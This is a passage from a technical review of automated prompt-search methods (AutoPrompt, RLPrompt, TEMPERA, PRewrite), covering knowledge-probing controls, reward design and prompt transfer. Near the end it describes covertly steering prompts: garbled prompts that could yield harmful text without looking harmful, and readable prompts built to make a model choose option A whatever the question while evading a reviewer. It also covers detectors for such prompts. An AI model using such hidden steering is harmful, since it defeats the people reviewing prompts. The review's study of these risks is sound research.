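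They then ran prompt searches on models that could not supply the facts. One had BERT's architecture but random weights throughout, so any correct answer had to come from the search. AutoPrompt scored 0% on it, while OptiPrompt, their own soft-prompt method, scored about 20%. In the other, they randomised only BERT's token embeddings, which cut the link between a name and anything BERT had learned about it. AutoPrompt still scored 57.5% on continents, 30.3% on the positions that athletes play and 26.5% on native languages. For each of these relations, every correct answer was the most common one in the training data. On most other relations, AutoPrompt scored close to zero.

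The 0% doesn't rule out that AutoPrompt's prompts taught BERT answers, because a random network is much harder to steer with real words than a trained one. With AutoPrompt's prompts, the trained BERT gave the most common training answer more than 95% of the time for six relations. The prompt for positions that people have held was "explorers voting municipal ↔ consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" to every question. Barring answers from the prompt couldn't prevent this, because "consecrated" suggests a bishop without naming one. The prompt for occupations even contained "politicians", the plural of the most common answer.

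When asked for athletes' positions, AutoPrompt's prompt nearly always produced "midfielder". It scored 41.7%, which is also the share of test answers that are "midfielder". Shin and colleagues had presented this relation as a success because the handwritten prompt scored 0.5% and AutoPrompt's trigger tokens were related to sport.

To see how much of the overall gain came from this source, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if at least one of three models fitted only to the training facts could predict it, and hard otherwise. The models were the name-based classifier and two fine-tuned versions of BERT, one with random embeddings and one with random weights throughout. The table gives precision-at-1 in percent.

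| Facts | Handwritten | Mined | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts and 2.4 on the hard ones. Neither figure exactly measures learning or knowledge, because BERT may really know an easy fact, such as that a particular French writer's native language is French, and a better classifier might guess some of the hard ones.

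The small lead on hard facts also hides large differences between relations. For country of citizenship, the handwritten prompt was "[X] is [Y] citizen", which fits an adjective such as "Danish", but LAMA's answers are country names. That prompt scored zero, while AutoPrompt's scored 43.1% on the hard facts, so AutoPrompt very probably uncovered knowledge that the handwritten prompt's bad wording had hidden. For membership of organisations, however, AutoPrompt scored 19.8% on the hard facts and the handwritten prompt 34.9%.

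Nearly every place has a different capital, so there are almost no common answers to learn when the task is to name a place's capital or the place a capital belongs to. On these two relations, AutoPrompt averaged 58% and the handwritten prompts averaged 68%.

### A test with evenly spread answers

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a new test called WIKI-UNI. It has the same 41 relations as LAMA, but every answer within a relation is correct for the same number of facts. With the handwritten prompts, the larger version of BERT scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Its answers hardly adapted to the new questions. For each relation, the five most common correct answers covered on average 8% of the facts in WIKI-UNI, but BERT gave its five most common predictions for 52% of them.

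They also tested BERT with the subject hidden. In more than half the relations, its predictions correlated strongly (above 0.6) with those it made with the subject included. The closer the subject-free predictions were to the distribution of answers in LAMA, the better that type of prompt scored. For the relation "work location", the mined prompt "was born in" scored 40.3%, while the handwritten "used to work in" scored 11.0%. The mined prompt describes the wrong relation, but it scored higher because it made BERT more likely to predict the cities that are common in LAMA.

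Cao and colleagues concluded that better prompts fit the dataset's answers more closely and do not retrieve more knowledge. Their evidence for the closer fit is good, but the drop from 30.4% to 16.5% could have more than one cause. Giving every answer equal weight also gives more weight to obscure places and people, which probably appeared less often in BERT's training text. Wiland and colleagues add that seven relations supply more than half of WIKI-UNI's facts. The 16.5% score is still about ten times what BERT would get by giving one fixed answer per relation, so it was using some information about the subjects, even if part of it was only clues in their names.

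Comparing different prompts on the same balanced test avoids most of these difficulties. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) does this with the published AutoPrompt prompts and restricts the model's answers to the right type, such as cities for a birthplace.

| Model | LAMA, handwritten | LAMA, AutoPrompt | WIKI-UNI, handwritten | WIKI-UNI, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
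| BERT-base | 37.1 | 43.9 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| BERT-large | 38.7 | 43.5 | 22.6 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 36.4 | 42.3 | 20.1 | 18.8 |

AutoPrompt's lead of 5 to 7 points on LAMA disappears when the answers are evenly spread. Restricting the choice of answers accounts for much of the rest of the original lead. With BERT-base, the restriction raised the handwritten prompts' score by 6 points over the unrestricted test, but AutoPrompt's by less than 2. So the search had found, among other things, wording that elicits the right kind of answer, as in the citizenship example, which improves the prompt but isn't evidence of more facts.

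Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the prompt's bias toward certain answers directly. They ran each prompt with the subject hidden and subtracted the resulting internal vector from the vector for the full question. With BERT-base on WIKI-UNI, scores rose to 24.2% for the handwritten prompts and 24.7% for AutoPrompt's. For the religion of Albanians, BERT's prediction changed from "Christian" to LAMA's answer, "Muslim". A prompt's bias can therefore hide knowledge a model has, as well as make it appear to have knowledge it lacks. In this test, the bias hid about as much knowledge with handwritten prompts as with AutoPrompt's.

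### Sentences with false facts

Shin and colleagues also put a sentence stating the fact before the prompt, so that BERT could read the answer instead of recalling it. BERT with AutoPrompt scored 90.7%, compared with 58.0% for a 2017 system trained to extract relations from text. The researchers then replaced the answer in each sentence with a random alternative, counted that alternative as correct, and searched for new prompts on the altered data. For example, they changed the actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire.

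BERT's score fell to 56.4%, while the older system's stayed about the same, at 58.8%. BERT had evidently not relied on the sentence alone. Shin and colleagues attribute the drop to its background knowledge, but a bias towards common answers could also have lowered the score, because random replacements make those answers less likely to be correct.

Nobody had fitted the handwritten prompts to training facts, yet their score fell even further, from 69.1% to 28.0%. Most of the effect therefore probably comes from associations that BERT already had, whether facts or stereotypes. The wrong answers weren't always the true facts. When a sentence about the guitarist Alex Lifeson named his band as Aerosmith instead of Rush, RoBERTa answered "Kiss".

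### What later controls add

Some of the correct answers behind AutoPrompt's 43.3% needed no knowledge of the subject, so the score is not a lower bound on the share of LAMA's facts stored in BERT. The broader idea that one prompt can understate a model's knowledge has better support. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) used many prompts for each fact and found that models store more facts than the best single template retrieves, although using more prompts also makes it more likely that an answer is correct by chance.

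Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested the idea by measuring how often a model ranks correct answers to a question above plausible wrong ones. They compared rankings based on the model's output probabilities with rankings from a simple classifier applied to its internal vectors. To keep the classifier from supplying the facts itself, they trained it on separate questions and chose relations whose answers are hard to guess, such as spouses and authors. Across three models, the classifier's rankings showed on average 40% more knowledge than the best output-based ranking. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

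The cleanest control uses facts that are independent of one another. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and drew most of their details, such as birth date and university, uniformly at random. They trained models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. One person's birth date can't be inferred from another's, so fine-tuning could teach a model how to answer the test questions without giving it the answers.

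Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could memorise a biography and still be unable to answer questions about it, however they fine-tuned it. A companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports that accuracy was 9.7% when the model had read one biography of each person, and over 96.6% when it had read five versions with different wording and sentence order. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't search for prompts, but the same design would work for AutoPrompt, with a search on half of the people and a test on the rest.

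## RLPrompt: learning a prompt word by word from rewards

AutoPrompt needs the task model's gradients and works best with plenty of labelled data. RLPrompt, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2022, works with 16 examples per class and without those gradients. It uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to write prompts, with only the prompts' scores as feedback. Many of the resulting prompts score well but look like nonsense, so they are hard for a person to check.

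### How the prompt writer learns

RLPrompt writes prompts with distilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, and a small extra network. For each new token, distilGPT-2 computes a vector of 768 numbers from the prompt so far. The extra network alters this vector before distilGPT-2 converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts only the extra network's 3.1 million parameters.

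For classification, one round of training has four steps:

1. The prompt writer samples 16 prompts, one token at a time, from the 256 most probable tokens at each position.
2. The task model runs with each prompt on all the training examples.
3. A reward function turns the task model's label probabilities into one number per prompt.
4. A method called soft Q-learning updates the extra network so that higher-scoring prompts become more probable.

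After training, the researchers take the most probable token at each position and discard the network, which leaves a prompt of two or five tokens.

Soft Q-learning treats the network's score for each possible next token as an estimate of the reward to come, written $Q$. The scores determine the probabilities:

$$\pi(z_t \mid z_{<t}) = \frac{\exp Q(z_{<t}, z_t)}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp Q(z_{<t}, v)}$$

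Here $z_{<t}$ is the prompt so far and $z_t$ is the next token. For the last token, $Q$ should equal the reward of the finished prompt. For an earlier token, it should equal $\log \sum_v \exp Q$ over the tokens that could come next, which is close to the highest of their $Q$ values. Suppose only two tokens can follow "Absolutely", and they complete prompts with rewards of 2 and 0. The prompt writer then picks the better token with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%, and "Absolutely" gets a $Q$ of $\ln(e^2+1) \approx 2.1$. In this way, a good ending raises the $Q$ of the tokens before it. The prompt writer still picks the worse token 12% of the time, so it keeps exploring.

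RLPrompt gets only one number per prompt, while AutoPrompt gets an estimate for every possible replacement, so RLPrompt needs more queries. A five-token search runs for 12,000 rounds and, with 32 training examples, needs about six million runs of the task model. That took no more than about four hours on one graphics card with RoBERTa-large, but six million calls to a paid online service could be expensive. However, RLPrompt samples whole prompts instead of changing one token at a time, so it is more likely to find two words that help only in combination.

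### Comparing prompts on the same input

Some inputs earn high rewards with almost any prompt. To turn "The food is disgusting" into a positive review, a model has to change only one word, whereas a long complaint may need rewriting throughout. Deng and colleagues therefore sample a set of prompts $Z(x)$ for each input $x$ and compare them only with each other:

$$z\text{-score}(z, x) = \frac{R_x(z) - \text{mean}_{z' \in Z(x)} R_x(z')}{\text{stdev}_{z' \in Z(x)} R_x(z')}$$

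Suppose two prompts earn 90 and 86 on an easy sentence, and two others earn 50 and 40 on a hard one. With raw rewards, the weaker prompt on the easy sentence scores higher than the better prompt on the hard one. After the conversion, the better prompt on each sentence gets +1 and the weaker one gets −1. Later methods with group-relative rewards make the same comparison.

The conversion also discards how far apart the prompts' rewards are. A lead of 4 points counts as much as a lead of 10, so when all the prompts are about equally good, training may reinforce noise. The z-score still helped in a test on rewriting reviews. Training with raw rewards collapsed easily until the researchers rescaled them by hand, and even then the z-score version did better and was more stable.

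### Penalising a prompt that favours one class

To discourage prompts that make one class likely for every input, Deng and colleagues reward the gap between the probability of the right label $c$ and that of its strongest competitor:

$$\text{Gap}(c) = P(c) - \max_{c' \neq c} P(c')$$

RLPrompt takes the probability of the right label minus that of the most likely wrong label. It multiplies this gap by 200 if it is positive, meaning the prediction is correct, and by 180 otherwise. If the right label has a probability of 0.6 and the most likely wrong label has 0.3, the gap is 0.3 and the reward is +60. If the two probabilities are swapped, the reward is −54.

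The next table compares two invented prompts on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The one-sided prompt gives "great" a probability of 0.90 and "terrible" 0.05 for every review. The useful prompt gives the right word 0.30 and the wrong word 0.10. In both cases, the remaining probability goes to other words.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Average probability of right label | Average gap reward |
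|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 50% | 0.475 | +8.5 |
| Useful | 100% | 0.30 | +40 |

A search that rewarded only the right label's probability would choose the one-sided prompt, but the gap reward is higher for the useful one. In the earlier AutoPrompt example, the gap reward falls from +18 to −3.6, because the right label's total rises from 0.14 to 0.30 while the wrong label's rises from 0.05 to 0.32.

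Nearly all of this effect comes from the subtraction. With the constants Deng and colleagues use, the reward passes through zero when the two labels are equally probable, and only its slope changes there, from 180 to 200. The reward therefore doesn't jump, although they describe the design as adding a large, sudden increase in reward for success. The steeper slope slightly raises the one-sided prompt's average reward, which would be exactly zero if the multipliers were equal.

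The protection also depends on balanced data. If 90% of the reviews were positive, the one-sided prompt would average about +138 and win easily. RLPrompt's training sets had the same number of examples in each class. On two of them, training with the piecewise reward produced strong prompts more consistently across five random seeds than training without it.

### Accuracy with 16 examples per class

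The main experiment used RoBERTa-large as the task model on seven datasets. Six contained film, restaurant or product reviews, and one contained news stories. Each dataset had 16 training and 16 validation examples per class. Deng and colleagues report results for four more datasets in an appendix. The table gives average test accuracy in percent. Black-box tuning adjusts a soft prompt without using gradients.

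| Method | Seven main datasets | Four more datasets | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 68.6 | 40.2 | 58.3 |
| One solved example per class | 72.2 | 48.6 | 63.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 56.7 | 54.1 | 55.7 |
| Black-box tuning, 50 soft tokens | 74.7 | 64.6 | 71.0 |
| RLPrompt, 5 tokens | 75.8 | 68.0 | 73.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.5 | 84.1 | 74.8 |

RLPrompt beats fine-tuning by 6.3 points on the main datasets but trails it slightly over all eleven. Its lead comes from the four review datasets with two classes, where it averages 91% and fine-tuning averages 78%. Three of the four datasets in the appendix have 6 to 14 classes. Because each class has 16 examples, these datasets also have more training data, which probably helps fine-tuning more than RLPrompt.

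AutoPrompt scored low mainly because it had little data. It reached 75.0% on SST-2 here, compared with the 91.4% that Shin and colleagues reported for RoBERTa with the full training set. RLPrompt reached 92.5% with only 32 training examples.

Unlike AutoPrompt, RLPrompt doesn't choose its own label words. The choice of words hardly mattered on SST-2, where RLPrompt's accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% with three different pairs of label words, while the handwritten prompt's ranged from 77% to 83%. On the news dataset, replacing "World, Sports, Business, Tech" with "Global, Athletics, Finance, Technology" cut RLPrompt's accuracy from 77.6% to 65.3%. The handwritten prompt's accuracy fell by about as much, so the search did not make up for the worse labels.

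### Rewriting reviews, and how people rated the results

In the second task, GPT-2 rewrites a negative restaurant review as a positive one, or the reverse, while keeping the rest of its meaning. The search has no pairs of original and rewritten reviews to learn from. Its reward is the sum of two automatic scores. One compares the embeddings of the input and output to estimate how much of the content is kept, and the other is the probability that a trained classifier assigns to the desired sentiment.

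Deng and colleagues then multiplied each output's scores for content, style and fluency, and averaged the products. The largest GPT-2 averaged 61.4 with RLPrompt's prompts and 53.4 with three handwritten ones. But the handwritten prompts ranged from 47.4 to 62.3, and the best, which included the phrase "a rewrite of the text, which is more positive", scored slightly higher than RLPrompt's average. The search therefore did about as well as a person who tried a few prompts and kept the best one.

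Two features of the test make these scores harder to interpret. The search was rewarded for raising the same content metric used in the evaluation, so a flaw in that metric could inflate both the reward and the content score. Every method also generated 32 outputs for each review and kept the one with the highest reward, which helps even without a prompt. With no prompt, GPT-2 scored 94.8 for style, presumably because one of the 32 outputs usually had the right sentiment by chance, but only 37.4 for content.

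Five graduate students fluent in English also rated 100 outputs from each of three systems on a scale of 1 to 5. One of the systems, DiRR, fine-tunes GPT-2 itself.

| System | Automatic joint score | Content | Style | Fluency | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiRR | 59.6 | 4.83 | 4.69 | 4.64 | 4.72 |
| Handwritten prompt | 53.4 | 4.25 | 4.38 | 4.86 | 4.49 |
| RLPrompt | 61.4 | 4.41 | 4.68 | 4.80 | 4.63 |

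The raters confirmed that RLPrompt did better than the handwritten prompt, but they ranked DiRR first, while RLPrompt had the highest automatic score. The most likely reason is the fluency metric, which was only 75.6 out of 100 for DiRR and 89.5 for RLPrompt, though the raters saw little difference in fluency. Agreement among the raters was only fair (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the small gap between the top two is uncertain. Even so, the automatic score probably overstated how well RLPrompt compares with fine-tuning.

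### Why the prompts are nonsense

One of the prompts that RLPrompt found for making reviews positive is "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". The reward doesn't favour readable text, and nearly all five-token strings are unreadable, so most of the high-scoring ones are likely to be unreadable too. The prompts for this task aren't entirely random, though, because they contain many words about comparison, such as "contrasts", "differed" and "Difference".

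To find out how much making prompts readable would hurt performance, Deng and colleagues ran the search again with a fluency constraint. At each position, they limited the prompt writer to the 20 tokens that GPT-2 rated most likely to come next. They measured the prompts' fluency by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing among at each step. Average perplexity fell from 254,000 to 82. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it predicted the original prompts less well than a model that gave every token equal probability would have.

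The constrained search produced prompts such as "I love my life (" and "The best is good", which set a mood but contain no instruction to rewrite the text. The style score stayed high, but the content score fell from 72.1 to 52.4 and the joint score from 61.4 to about 47.

This is weak evidence that readable prompts work less well. The best handwritten prompt was readable and had a joint score of 62.3, but it was much longer than five tokens. Twenty choices at each of five positions allow only 3.2 million prompts, and few of those can state the task. The experiment mainly shows that very short prompts made of predictable words work badly. Later methods allow longer prompts and train a whole language model to write them, in one case with a KL penalty that limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

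For classification, one ordinary word can be enough. Deng and colleagues noticed that many of their sentiment prompts contained emphatic words such as "Absolutely" and "downright". With only "Absolutely" between the review and the blank, RoBERTa-large reached 91.7% on SST-2, within a point of the full five-token search. On the news dataset, the nonsense string "imentariesariesaryary" reached 80%, and no one has explained why.

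### What the strange tokens do

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) later studied garbled prompts in *Prompts have evil twins*. They started with a readable prompt, had a model write 100 responses to it, and used gradients to search for another prompt that made the same responses likely. For "Describe the star formation process", the search returned "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". They then used KL divergence to measure how much each new prompt changed the model's distribution of responses from the original, with zero meaning no change. The garbled prompt scored 4.4, which was closer to the original than the 16.3 scored by a fluent question about how new stars form, written by GPT-4.

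Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined 208 ten-token prompts that made the model Pythia-6.9B produce a particular sentence. They could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the output. The removable tokens were probably there only because the search had to fill ten positions. Other tokens were fillers that couldn't be deleted but could be replaced by many unrelated tokens. A smaller group were keywords loosely linked to the output. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland". The last token mattered most, and it usually led naturally into the first word of the output.

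The same paper describes the original aim of outperforming handwritten prompts as "somewhat obsolete", because newer models follow plain instructions much better. Deng and colleagues saw a hint of this in the rewriting task, where learned prompts beat handwritten ones on the small versions of GPT-2, but handwritten prompts generally beat learned prompts transferred to the large versions. Garbled prompts can still raise scores, though. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) deletes tokens from clear worked examples until they look incoherent, and on several tasks the resulting prompts matched or beat those from leading optimisers.

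In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues searched for readable prompts unrelated to the task. The search rejected any candidate containing words from the subject or problem-solving advice. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% with these prompts and 68.0% with those from PromptWizard, an optimiser whose prompts do describe the task. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, near-gibberish prompts scored 55.2%, while the best of seven standard prompts scored 41.1%. The three smaller models in the study did no better on average with the irrelevant prompts than with the best alternative.

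The irrelevant prompts raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on school maths problems to 92.0%, but part of the gain may come from how the model presents its answers. None of the standard prompts got it above 83.1%, which is surprisingly low given that the older Phi-4 scored 93.4% on a sample of similar problems in the study by Thakur and colleagues. Even the gibberish prompts kept a few English words that specified the format of the final answer. If the standard prompts more often led to answers that the scoring program couldn't read, a prompt could raise the score without improving the reasoning.

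### Moving a prompt to another model

A discrete prompt can run on any model. To test how well prompts transfer, Deng and colleagues searched for two-token prompts for SST-2 on seven versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2, then tried each prompt on all the other models. Prompts from GPT-2 small scored 80.5% on that model and 83.8% on GPT-2 large. Prompts from GPT-2 large scored 88.1% on that model but only 69.6% on GPT-2 small. They concluded that prompts transfer better from small models to large ones than the reverse, so it may be possible to save compute by searching on a small model and using the resulting prompts on a large one.

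But larger models also tend to be more accurate with any prompt. A fairer comparison is with the prompts found on the receiving model itself. The results below are averages over the nine pairs of different-sized models within the two families.

| Direction | Change from the score on the original model | Difference from the receiving model's own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Small to large | +1.4 points | −6.8 points |
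| Large to small | −12.8 points | −4.6 points |

Compared with the receiving model's own prompts, transferred prompts lost slightly more accuracy when moved to a larger model than to a smaller one. Small-to-large transfer therefore looks better mostly because larger models are more accurate. Searching on a small model is still useful when searching on the large one is impossible, but the resulting prompts score nearly seven points lower on average than the large model's own.

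Other studies also disagree about whether prompts transfer better from large models to small ones or the reverse. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, ran AutoPrompt's factual prompts on 15 models and found that prompts from larger models tended to lose more accuracy on other models (a correlation of 0.6). In *Prompts have evil twins*, garbled prompts transferred well from large to small models within the Pythia family, but worse from small to large. That study measured how closely the responses matched those to the original prompt, which is a stricter test than choosing the right one of two labels.

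Using two models in the search can help. Rakotonirina and colleagues used BERT-base to propose AutoPrompt's candidates and T5-large to choose among them, which raised average accuracy across the 15 models from 26.9% to 29.5%. Other combinations helped much less or lowered accuracy. These averages are low, since always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 26.9% on the same test.

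Results with recent models are similarly mixed, even when the prompts are readable:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models on an entailment task. Giving a model the prompt optimised for another changed its accuracy by −1.4% on average.
- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised prompts on DeepSeek-V3. They usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and sometimes they did worse than the starting prompt.
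- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut worked examples down to the minimum that each model needed. The shortened prompts from Gemma-2-9B worked on all five other models, and those from Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none.

The irrelevant prompts that Batorski and colleagues found for one model and benchmark generally worked poorly on others. On OLMo-3-7B, the prompt found for school maths scored 89.7% on maths problems, while the prompt found for medical questions scored 14.2% on the same maths problems. Anyone who moves an optimised prompt to another model or task, or whose provider updates the model, needs to test it again.

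### Approving a prompt that nobody can read

Suppose a company has to approve a prompt before using it to rewrite customers' reviews. If the prompt asks for a more positive version with the same meaning, the company can notice that it doesn't mention keeping prices and dates, and can check whether the outputs follow the instruction. A prompt like "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" contains no readable instruction to check against, so the company has to rely entirely on tests, which can easily miss rare failures. If a prompt fails on 1% of inputs, a test on 100 random cases has a 37% chance of missing the problem, and a test on 300 still has a 5% chance.

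Unreadable prompts are also hard to modify. A reviewer can add a sentence about prices to a readable prompt and have a fair idea of its effect, but small changes to an unreadable one can ruin the result. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens in AutoPrompt's prompts for BERT-base, the prompts kept only 23% of their accuracy. Adding a requirement may therefore mean defining a new reward and running another search.

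An unreadable prompt could also hide its purpose. Melamed and colleagues warn that someone could build a prompt that produces harmful text without looking harmful, and they suggest filters that reject text with high perplexity. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained simple classifiers that used the model's internal activity to distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones, with high accuracy across various models. But these classifiers only show that a program probably wrote the prompt, which a reviewer of automated prompt search already knows.

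People can make some sense of these prompts after seeing their outputs. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, the four researchers themselves marked the tokens they thought mattered, and these tended to be the hardest to replace. But they could see both the prompt and its output, while a reviewer has to predict outputs that don't exist yet.

Readable prompts can also have hidden effects. Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make a model choose option A whatever the question. They told the generator to use themes of being first but not to give the instruction openly. With the resulting prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose A on 99.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% when a prompt directly ordered it to pick the first answer and 56.7% with the gibberish versions. The readable prompts were more dangerous in this case, because a reviewer could understand every word and still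 not see what they would do.

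## PRewrite: training a language model to rewrite prompts

Unlike RLPrompt, two other reinforcement learning methods keep their prompts readable. TEMPERA only rearranges text people have already written, and PRewrite trains a large language model that already writes good English. The PRewrite experiments compare four rewards on the same task, and the reward that matched the reported metric did not produce the best score on that metric.

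### A fixed menu of edits

*TEMPERA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts with a complete prompt containing an instruction, a few solved examples and a set of label words. The prompt writer then makes a series of edits. It can swap two phrases of the instruction, delete a phrase, repeat a phrase, exchange one solved example for another, or change label words such as "positive" and "negative" to "great" and "terrible". A four-phrase instruction allows only 14 edits: six swaps, four deletions and four repetitions.

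After each edit, the reward is the change in a score much like RLPrompt's gap reward, but based on log-probabilities. If $s_t$ is the score after edit $t$, the rewards add up to

$$(s_1 - s_0) + (s_2 - s_1) + \dots + (s_T - s_{T-1}) = s_T - s_0$$

The total (ignoring a small discount for later edits) is therefore the improvement over the starting prompt, but a harmful edit costs something immediately.

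TEMPERA also edits the prompt separately for each input, so a story about share prices and a story about football can get different solved examples. On AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, this raised accuracy to 84.3%, compared with 81.3% for a version whose edits didn't depend on the input. It made no difference on SST-2, a set of film reviews.

TEMPERA's edits keep every prompt fairly readable, but they can't add new wording to the instruction, because "adding" a phrase only repeats one already there. So no series of edits can turn "Given text, classify whether it is good or bad" into a request for step-by-step reasoning. Most of TEMPERA's gains came from edits to other parts of the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues removed the instruction edits, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on AG News and by half a point or less on two sets of film reviews.

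### Rewriting without a menu

Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues (2024), in *PRewrite*, used a language model as the prompt writer and let it produce any text. Their models came from Google's PaLM 2 family. One round of training works like this:

1. PaLM 2-S, a smaller member of the family, receives a draft instruction and a meta-prompt, which is an instruction about how to rewrite instructions. The meta-prompt asks for rephrasing, specific requirements or both.
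2. PaLM 2-S writes a new instruction.
3. The task model, either a frozen copy of PaLM 2-S or the larger PaLM 2-L, uses the new instruction to answer questions from the training set.
4. A metric compares the answers with the reference answers, and the resulting reward updates the prompt writer.

The draft and the meta-prompt stay the same throughout training, so the prompt writer learns only which rewrites of that draft score well on one task. It doesn't learn to improve instructions in general, and a new task needs a new training run.

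Kong and colleagues obtained the final instruction in two ways. In PRewrite-I, the rewriting model generates one instruction, using the most probable token at each position. PRewrite-S samples ten instructions and keeps the one that scores best on the development set.

### The objective and its penalty

The update rule is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed to stop a model from changing too much on the evidence of one batch. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its probability before the update. Let $A$ be the advantage, meaning how much better the result was than expected. For each token, PPO maximises

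$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ within the given range. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10, it appeared in an instruction that did better than expected, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Raising its probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing more. In tests on seven simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues put random behaviour at 0 and the best result at 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit at all.

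Clipping restrains each update, but many small updates can still take the writer a long way from normal English. The KL penalty limits the total distance. Kong and colleagues don't write out their objective, but they describe the training as very similar to the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which penalises distance from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Applied to prompts, that gives

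$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(z) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_0(z)} \right]$$

Here $z$ is a rewritten instruction and $R(z)$ is its reward. $\pi_\theta(z)$ is the current probability that the prompt writer produces $z$ from the meta-prompt and draft, and $\pi_0(z)$ is that probability before training. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two versions of the writer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it.

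The penalty lowers the score of a garbled instruction much more than that of a readable one. Suppose each instruction has ten tokens, and the untrained writer gives each token a probability of 0.3 in the readable instruction and 0.00001 in the garbled one. If training made either instruction almost certain, the logarithm would be about 12 for the readable one and 115 for the garbled one. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalties are 0.12 and 1.15. The readable instruction would score $0.50 - 0.12 = 0.38$ with an accuracy of only 50%, while the garbled one would score −0.15 even if every answer were right.

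In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) measured this trade-off when they trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone. As they let the model move further from its starting point, the reward rose and the text became less natural.

The penalty works only if the starting model writes well. *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Personalized Text Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Google paper by several of the same researchers, suggests how much that matters. They trained a rewriter to summarise a user's past writing for a frozen PaLM 2, which then finished a new text in that user's voice. Reinforcement learning alone produced strings such as "bold bold bold bold", and the finished texts were worse than with the original prompts. When the rewriter was first trained on examples of good prompts, reinforcement learning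 produced readable prompts and much better scores. Kong and colleagues credit both the capable starting model and the penalty for PRewrite's readable prompts, but they didn't test either one alone.

The penalty also doesn't depend on whether an instruction is useful, so a fluent sentence that scores well because of a flaw in the metric is penalized no more than any other equally likely sentence.

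### What PRewrite achieved with PaLM 2

The table gives test scores in percent, with PaLM 2-S as the task model. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and Natural Questions is a set of factual questions. The Natural Questions score is exact match, and the other scores are accuracy.

| Instruction | AG News | SST-2 | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 76.9 | 96.3 | 24.1 | 29.9 |
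| PRewrite-I (single output) | 84.5 | 96.5 | 29.3 | 52.0 |
| PRewrite-S (best of ten) | 85.2 | 96.6 | 30.2 | 53.6 |

With PaLM 2-L as the task model, PRewrite-S raised the GSM8K score from 37.0% to 83.8%. The gain was so large in large part because the initial prompt was poor, just the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark. The best rewrite was "Provide a solution to the problem in a clear and concise manner", which a person could easily have written. Promptbreeder, an evolutionary method, had reached 83.9% with the same model, a difference of about one question in 1,319. But Promptbreeder used 56 mutation prompts and 39 thinking-style descriptions, while PRewrite needed only one meta-prompt.

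The winning instruction for PaLM 2-L was "Solve the problem by following the steps in the SOLUTION", although the prompt contained no solution. Kong and colleagues interpreted it as a creative way to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The instruction is readable, but a reviewer would probably have rejected it as a mistake.

Accuracy on SST-2 barely rose because the draft already scored 96.3%. The improvement to 96.6% amounts to two or three more correct answers on the 871 test sentences, and sampling ten instructions added another tenth of a point, or one sentence. The final instruction, "sentiment classification from text", was much shorter than the draft.

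On AG News, the rewrite states the same task as the draft in nearly the same words, differing mainly in that it doesn't number the four categories. The numbers may have led PaLM 2-S to give answers such as "3", which a program checking for "Business" would mark wrong. That could explain the eight-point gain, in which case the search improved the form of the answers more than the classification.

### An uneven comparison with earlier methods

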